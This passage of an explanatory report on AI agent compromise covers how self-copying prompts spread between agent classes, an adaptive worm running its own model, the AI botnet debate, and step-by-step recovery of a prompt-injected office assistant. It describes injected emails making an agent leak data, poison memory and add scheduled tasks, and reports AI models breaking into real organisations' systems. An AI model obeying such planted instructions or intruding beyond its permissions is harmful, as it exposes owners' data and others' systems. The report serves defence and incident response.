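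Zhang and colleagues estimate reproduction numbers of 2.0 for agents running Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 for those running MiniMax M2.5. They multiplied each model's success rate by five, the number of other agents they assume each agent meets in a round of contact. The figures count new infections in a single round, so an agent that stayed infected for several rounds would infect more.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, cleaning half of the infected agents in every round still left 37% to 58% of agents infected in the long run. When each agent had only one contact per round and attacks succeeded at the average rate, the same cleaning rate ended the outbreak. This supports limiting how many others each agent may message, which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also recommends. But the model assumes that all agents mix freely and are as easy to infect as in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues expect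 real outbreaks to be slower, partly because people may notice the strange requests.

### Two classes of agent

A company's agents don't all have the same contacts, and averaging across them can hide how they infect each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared memory. Isolated agents have fewer connections but still read some of what the networked agents produce. In an office, the networked agents might be people's assistants, and an isolated agent might be one that does the accounts and has no mailbox but has access to a shared folder.

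The table is Matsuoka's matrix. Each entry gives the number of agents that one infected agent would infect before someone removes it, first without controls and then with them.

| | To networked agents | To isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| **From a networked agent** | 0.75 → 0.35 | 0.40 → 0.08 |
| **From an isolated agent** | 0.55 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.12 |

Without controls, an infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents, and an infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.45 other isolated ones. Both numbers are below 1, so an infection would die out in either class alone.

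Together, the classes keep it going. One infected networked agent leads to 0.75 networked and 0.40 isolated infections, or 1.15 in total. In the next round, the expected numbers are

- networked: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.55 ≈ 0.78
- isolated: 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.48

The total is now 1.26 and continues to rise. After a few rounds, it grows by a nearly constant factor, which is the combined reproduction number. Mathematically, this is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

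R = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2.

Without controls, R = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.092, so the number of new infections doubles about every eight rounds. With controls, R = (0.47 + √0.0849) / 2 ≈ 0.381, so the infection dies out.

If a and d are both below 1, R exceeds 1 exactly when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d). Here bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so the company could stop the growth by weakening just one link between the classes. Halving the 0.55, for instance by checking the accounts agent's reports before the assistants read them, would reduce R to about 0.96.

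Matsuoka treats each matrix entry as the product of five factors: how often the agents come into contact, how long the infected agent stays active, and the chances that the text arrives, works and persists. A control that changes one factor can affect a single entry, a row or a column.

| Control | Factor it reduces | Entries it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking messages between the classes | Contact | The two links between classes, 0.40 and 0.55 |
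| Limiting how many agents a networked agent may message | Contact | The top row |
| Holding files for checking before isolated agents read them | Arrival | The right-hand column |
| Accepting only fixed fields from other agents | Whether the text works | The column of the class that receives them |
| Making standing instructions read-only | Persistence | The column of the class with the read-only files |
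| Finding infected agents sooner and cancelling their credentials | Time active | The row of the class where this happens |

If the company halved the time agents in both classes stayed infected, every matrix entry would halve, and R would fall from 1.092 to 0.546. Matsuoka's controlled matrix combines the effects of message isolation, checks on imported material, unchangeable startup files and faster removal, and does not separate how much each contributes.

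These values are invented for illustration. They show how feedback between classes can sustain an infection, but not how fast a real one would spread. A company could estimate its own values by releasing a harmless self-copying message in a closed copy of its system and counting the agents that pick it up.

### Many identical agents

The reproduction number doesn't cover attacks that reach many agents at once. If a company sends 1,000 agents the same hostile skill in an update, all of them may be compromised even if none can infect another. HalluSquatting could have a similar effect if many agents invented the same name.

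Matsuoka describes a near miss from July 2025, when an attacker used a stolen credential to put destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant for a popular code editor. The instructions told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Every user who installed that version received them from a source they had good reason to trust, but a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

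Outbreaks of self-copying prompts are also less predictable when all agents run the same model. Suppose a company uses ten models in equal numbers, each infected agent contacts five others, and a prompt works on only one of the models. Each infected agent then infects an average of 0.5 others (R = 0.5), so the outbreak fades. If all the agents ran the same one of those models, there would be a 90% chance that the prompt failed everywhere and a 10% chance that R was 5. The average R would still be 0.5, but the company would risk losing control of nearly all its agents.

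Using several models reduces the risk of an attack spreading between agents, but it gives the company more combinations to test. It also doesn't guarantee safety, since Zha and Wang's prompt crossed between frameworks without changes. It takes less work to give a new skill, model or harness version to a few agents first and wait before installing it on the rest. Giving each group of agents separate credentials also keeps a compromise of one group from exposing everything.

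### A worm that brings its own model

An AI worm can also spread without hijacking anyone's agent. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one that breaks into ordinary machines and installs its own agent on them (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The attacker supplies the agent and the model, which run using the victims' computing power.

Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops them. In the new worm, a language model examines each machine, plans an attack and tries something else if the plan fails. The model has open weights and is small enough to run on one graphics processor. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the model there. Smaller devices, such as cameras, can't run the model, so the worm's copies on them send requests to a captured machine that can.

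Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. They had given every machine a weakness common in company networks. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. In some runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

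We can't tell from this result how much of a well-maintained network the worm would capture, because every machine in the test could be broken into, which wouldn't be true at a company that patches promptly. However, the researchers left out features for hiding the worm, partly for safety, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

The usual network defences still apply, although some now have to work faster:

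- Patching closes the flaws the worm finds. Companies have less time to do it, because the worm can use an advisory soon after publication.
- Segmentation limits which machines the worm can reach. Keeping machines with powerful graphics processors in their own zone could also cut off copies on small devices from the model they need.
- Changing or cancelling stolen passwords and keys stops the worm from using them to log in elsewhere.
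- Monitoring may reveal a model running on a machine that has no reason to run one, or a camera repeatedly contacting a graphics server.

An outbound filter at the edge of the network is less useful against the worm than against a hijacked assistant, because the worm doesn't need a commercial model service and much of its traffic stays between the company's own machines.

Defences against prompt injection don't help at all, because the worm's agent is already following its owner's instructions.

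### The dispute over AI botnets

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a botnet run by a swarm of AI agents could control the whole internet within six to twelve months, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) collected reactions from security practitioners, many of them sceptical.

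Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said an AI swarm's need for models and computing power provides "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has captured its machines. With an AI swarm, providers of commercial models can detect attackers and cut them off, and attackers who use open models have to pay for computing.

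Others thought a swarm could do great harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

Guan and colleagues' worm undermines much of Lee's argument. The worm uses an open model, so no provider can close its account, and it runs on stolen graphics processors, so each infection costs the attacker nothing. Attackers can also run agents on model servers people leave open to the internet, as Symantec's honeypot showed. Sabin reports that Anthropic has already seen attackers move from Claude to open models after its safeguards hindered them.

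The need for computing power still limits such a worm. An ordinary botnet can use almost any connected device, but this worm can spread only while its copies can reach a captured machine with a suitable processor. It is also slow compared with earlier worms. It took a week to reach about 20 machines on a network full of weaknesses, whereas Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in ten minutes.

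A botnet of hijacked agents would have different limits, because each agent already has a model that its owner pays for. The constraint Lee describes applies if the agents use commercial models, since the providers can spot the shared prompt and block it, but not if the owners run private models.

The evidence supports Madduluri's concern better than Amodei's forecast. Guan and colleagues cite NotPetya, a 2017 worm that caused more than $10 billion of damage without AI and without taking over the internet. A worm that adapts to each machine could plausibly do similar harm in poorly maintained networks. But neither their experiment nor the work on self-copying prompts shows anything close to control of the whole internet, and Amodei gave few details of how that would happen. The forecast runs until September 2027, so it could still prove right.

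## Responding to a takeover

A quick response limits what an attacker can steal and how many other agents the attack can reach. The owner should decide in advance how to stop the agent, revoke its credentials, cut its connections, preserve the evidence, find out what it read and did, rebuild it, and return it to service gradually.

Suppose the owner of the office assistant has let it send contracts to one supplier, and a criminal takes over that supplier's mailbox. The criminal sends an email with a hidden passage. The assistant replies with a rival supplier's contract, saves a false preference in its notes, and adds a scheduled task that fetches new orders from a website. The mail tool allows the reply because it checks only the address. The proxy blocks the website, which gives the attack away. The response might go like this:

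| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:10 | The assistant reads the email, sends the contract, and changes its notes and schedule |
| 09:40 | The new task runs, the proxy refuses the connection, and the harness raises an alarm |
| 09:50 | The owner sees the alarm and stops the assistant |
| 09:55 | The owner revokes its credentials |
| 10:05 | The owner disconnects it from the network and shared folders |
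| 10:15 | A technician copies the logs, notes, schedule and settings |
| 11:00 | The technician traces the new task to the email and finds the sent contract |
| 11:15 | The owner phones both suppliers and warns colleagues |
| Wednesday | The technician rebuilds the assistant and tests it in a closed copy of the system |
| Thursday | The assistant returns, with permission only to read and summarise new mail |
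| Two weeks later | It gets back permission to send |

### The first half hour

Embrace The Red recommends a kill switch that disables agents immediately. For the office assistant, closing the chat window isn't enough, because a timer can start the next task. The switch has to stop model calls, running tools, timers, queued messages and any sub-agents. It also has to work from an account that the assistant can't use, and without relying on the model to follow a stop instruction.

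If possible, the owner should pause the machine rather than switch it off, because switching it off erases its working memory and any evidence there. But if pausing would take time, the owner should switch it off, because stopping the theft matters more than keeping the evidence.

The owner then revokes the mailbox and calendar tokens, the model key and any tokens that the assistant passed to sub-agents. These may keep working even if the owner changes their own password. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If the assistant had already obtained the courier token from the earlier example, that token might work until 10:15, and the owner would need to phone the courier company. Embrace The Red advises making agents' credentials replaceable, ideally automatically, which helps when one person has to deal with a dozen services.

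Next, the owner cuts the agent's connections. Matsuoka recommends blocking outgoing traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even if nobody yet knows where the hostile instructions are. Blocking only the website named in the alarm would be a mistake, because the attacker may have other channels. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they moved orders and data through paste sites, file drops and an open proxy, and switched to another channel whenever one failed.

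The technician should copy the evidence before anyone cleans the system. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists tamper-evident logs, the conversation history, the documents the agent retrieved, and snapshots of its memory and sandbox. Matsuoka adds hashes of the model, its prompt templates, skills and startup files, so that investigators can tell which ones changed.

### Tracing the attack

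The technician traces the new scheduled task back to the email that caused it, then checks everything the assistant did after reading that email. Without the second step, the technician might delete the task but miss the false preference in the notes.

Working out what happened can be a big job. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from five days of the July break-in. The office assistant would have taken far fewer in its 40 minutes, but the technician still has to separate what it read from what it sent. Suppose it opened 30 messages, one containing a login code. The logs show that only the contract was sent out, but they may not cover every channel, so the owner should also check for unfamiliar logins to the account the code belongs to.

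What needs to be cleaned up depends on the source of the attack. *PropGuard* (2026), a method for repairing teams of agents, distinguishes three cases. If a tool returned hostile text, the system discards that result and reruns the tool if necessary. If someone planted text in an agent's memory, the system removes it before the agent repeats the task. If the agent itself is the source, the system discards the agent's answer and generates a new one. The office assistant has both a hostile email and a poisoned memory, so repeating the task without the email would still leave the poisoned memory in place.

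AI can help investigate a takeover but isn't yet reliable enough to decide when the investigation is over. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud machines, along with the security alerts. The models were good at finding problems that the alerts pointed to, but often missed intrusions that hadn't triggered an alert. No model found and fixed every problem on even one machine.

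### Why replacing the model isn't enough

Replacing the model that obeyed the email may not be enough, because the hostile instructions are now in the notes and the schedule, and the harness will give them to the new model too. A more resistant model might ignore them, but it might also treat the false preference as the owner's.

Researchers have paid little attention to how to respond to a takeover. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counts 452 safeguards in the research it reviews, of which 14 correct a compromised system and only two deal with recovery.

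Matsuoka's analysis, one of the more detailed, lists what a defender has to reset in each place where instructions can survive. The table adapts the list to the office assistant.

| Where instructions survive | How they return | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The harness sends it back to the model at every step | Clear it, and quarantine the email before anyone reopens it |
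| Notes and other memory | The assistant reads them in later tasks | Rebuild them from entries whose source is known |
| Retrieval stores, such as a searchable mail index | A search finds the hostile text or a summary of it | Remove the source, then rebuild the index and summaries |
| Standing instructions and startup files | The harness loads them in every session | Restore signed copies kept where the assistant can't change them |
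| Scheduled tasks | A timer starts them | Compare the whole schedule with an approved list |
| Skills and plugins | The assistant loads their text or runs their scripts | Reinstall approved versions on a rebuilt machine, and replace every credential they could reach |
| Model files | The weights or prompt template contain the behaviour | Replace the whole package with a known good version |
| Backups and other agents | Someone restores the old state, or a shared folder copies it back | Check the backup, and reconnect other agents only after checking them |

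Criminals already use startup files this way. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages in npm, a large public collection of JavaScript code. It added a command to Claude Code's settings that ran at the start of each session, stealing credentials again and looking for other projects to infect. It also added a similar command to a popular code editor. The commands were ordinary code and didn't depend on manipulating a model, so replacing the model would not have stopped them.

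Replacing the model is necessary if someone has tampered with its weights. Matsuoka found no confirmed case of this in a publicly released model, so the agent's notes, skills and settings are a better place for most owners to start.

Rebuilding memory is safer than deleting the entries that look hostile, but it requires the harness to have recorded where each entry came from. Without that record, the owner could start with an empty memory and add back the important preferences by hand. For the office assistant, this might take an afternoon.

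### Backups that the agent can change

Yesterday's copy may also be infected, so restoring it may not remove the attack. Matsuoka describes attacks in two stages, in which one message plants a rule and another activates it weeks later. The technician therefore has to find when the hostile text first arrived, which may be long before the first visible harm. If the owner keeps daily backups for 14 days and someone planted the rule 20 days ago, every copy contains it.

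This is worse when an agent has access to its backups. A hijacked assistant could delete the clean copies or write hostile text into them. It could also shorten the storage period from 14 days to one, so that the backup software deletes the older copies without the agent issuing a delete command. Matsuoka therefore recommends preventing ordinary agents from accessing the backup accounts or changing how long copies are kept, and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

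*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) includes an example of a hostile backup. A user asked a team of agents to replace its memory file with a supplied copy, which described deleting a certain file as safe cleaning. One agent read the copy and reported the instruction. Another wrote it into memory and immediately deleted the file, although the user hadn't yet asked for any cleaning. The instruction was still in memory at the end of the run. This was a single run in which the researchers had given one agent the attacker's goal, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. But it suggests that a person or ordinary software, not the agent itself, should restore an agent's memory.

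### Returning the assistant to service

Before reconnecting the assistant, the technician should send the original email to the closed copy and confirm that the attack now fails. *SoK* recommends keeping each incident as a permanent test. The technician should also restart the closed copy several times, let the harness condense the copy's notes, restore a backup and connect the copy to a duplicate of the shared folder, since hostile text could come back at any of these points.

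Matsuoka recommends restoring network and messaging access in stages. The office assistant could begin by summarising new mail, then draft replies for approval, and only later send messages by itself. Its new credentials should allow only what the current stage requires. The owner should also fix whatever let the attack through, here by locking the schedule and listing which contracts each supplier may receive.

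Two weeks without suspicious behaviour don't prove that the assistant is clean. A hidden task might run only once a month, and a planted rule might take effect only when a particular phrase appears. This is another reason to rebuild the notes and settings rather than rely on monitoring.

### How defenders took over Gameover Zeus

An owner can clean one assistant, but an attacker who controls thousands will still have the rest. Network defenders have dealt with this problem in botnets by attacking the control channel. In a domain seizure, a court or registry takes a domain name away from the attacker. Sinkholing means redirecting captured machines to a server that the defender controls.

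Gameover Zeus, a botnet taken down in 2014, stole banking logins. The US Department of Justice estimated its size at 500,000 to one million machines and its victims' losses at more than $100 million. It had no central server, because the infected machines passed orders to one another. If a machine lost contact with the others, it calculated a list of up to 1,000 new domain names each week and tried them in turn. Defenders had to deal with every name on the list, because the criminals could regain control by registering just one.

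Security researchers, working with the FBI and foreign police, changed the infected machines' contact lists to point to the defenders' servers. Meanwhile, a US court ordered registries to redirect the fallback domain names to a substitute server. That server recorded which addresses contacted it, so internet providers could warn the owners of infected machines.

In July, about six weeks after the operation began, the Department of Justice reported that nearly all the active machines were contacting only the substitute server. But the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%, and the rest still needed cleaning. That month, researchers also found that criminals were building another botnet with a new version of the malware that didn't use the machine-to-machine network.

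### Who could do this for agents

Some of the same methods would work against hijacked agents. If the agents fetch orders from one website, as in Rehberger's demonstration, a registry could redirect the site's domain name to a sinkhole and learn which networks the agents are on. The sinkhole could also return a message telling each agent to delete the hostile task and inform its owner. Warning the owners seems safer, because such a message would inject instructions into strangers' agents, and Rehberger's agents sometimes followed orders only in part.

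Model providers can respond to a takeover by closing the account involved. When the SesameOp malware was found to be relaying commands through an OpenAI service, OpenAI disabled the API key and account that it and Microsoft believed the attackers had used. A hijacked agent, however, usually runs on the victim's own account. Closing that account would stop the attack, but it would also stop the victim's legitimate work. The hostile notes would remain, and another provider's model could read them if the victim switched. A provider could do less damage by blocking the hostile passage, suspending the agent's tool calls and alerting the customer.

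Registries can remove malicious skills. Matsuoka cites a study that confirmed 157 of 98,380 public skills as malicious. All 157 disappeared from the registries after the researchers reported them. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of them, so finding a single publisher can help registries remove a large share of malicious skills. Owners still have to clean their own machines, as with Gameover Zeus.

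Companies that host agents can pause them and disconnect them from the network, and operators can do the same for their own agents. But only operators can properly clean an agent's notes, schedules and settings. Taking down a large agent botnet would therefore still depend on thousands of separate operators, many of whom may not know how their agent stores its memory.

The comparison with botnets is weakest when the attacker's instructions are in ordinary documents. If the instructions came in a supplier's email, responders have no domain to seize. The supplier can delete the original, but copies may remain in other mailboxes, summaries and shared folders.

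Some attacks have no central server for defenders to shut down. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm, infected 796 npm packages in 2025 and published stolen data through GitHub projects that it created. Defenders still succeeded against the Gameover Zeus botnet, which had no central server, because its machines kept lists of contacts that researchers could alter. That method may not work against a prompt that spreads through everyday email, because the prompt needs no such list.

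When a model runs on captured hardware, no provider can stop it by closing an account. The adaptive worm built by Guan and colleagues ran this way, so responders would have to act on the captured machines themselves to take it down.

### Official guidance and duties to report

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on adopting agents. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agencies suggest combining individual agents' logs into one readable record for the whole system. This would help an investigator trace a hostile message from a weak agent to a more powerful one.

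In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published the most detailed US advice on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. They include building ways to stop agents quickly, holding drills, collecting evidence, strengthening containment before resuming, telling affected parties and notifying the government. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the agencies also want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

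The document's main definition, of a "control incident", covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. The office assistant's hijacking falls outside this definition because the agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction. It does fit NIST's usual definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers unauthorised threats to the confidentiality of information. An owner should therefore follow ordinary incident procedures and add the document's agent-specific steps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating those procedures as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, operators and users.

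The newest official advice, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), concerns criminals' own agents. It warns that these attack tools have made intrusions faster and more numerous, and recommends familiar measures such as patching software promptly and applying least privilege. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI is also trying to make intrusions easier to report.

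It is important to tell the people affected by a takeover, because they may not know about it. When Anthropic reviewed its security tests in July, it found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and two of the organisations it contacted hadn't noticed.

None of these US documents obliges the assistant's owner to report anything, but privacy law may. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, they must tell those people too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours, so the owner should check the current rule. Every US state also has its own data breach law, and the contract may require notice.

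If the stolen contract contained personal details and the 72-hour limit applied, the owner would have until about 11:00 on Friday to report the theft. By then the assistant would be back at work summarising mail, but the investigation might not be finished. The owner should still report on time with the facts known so far, and send the rest later.
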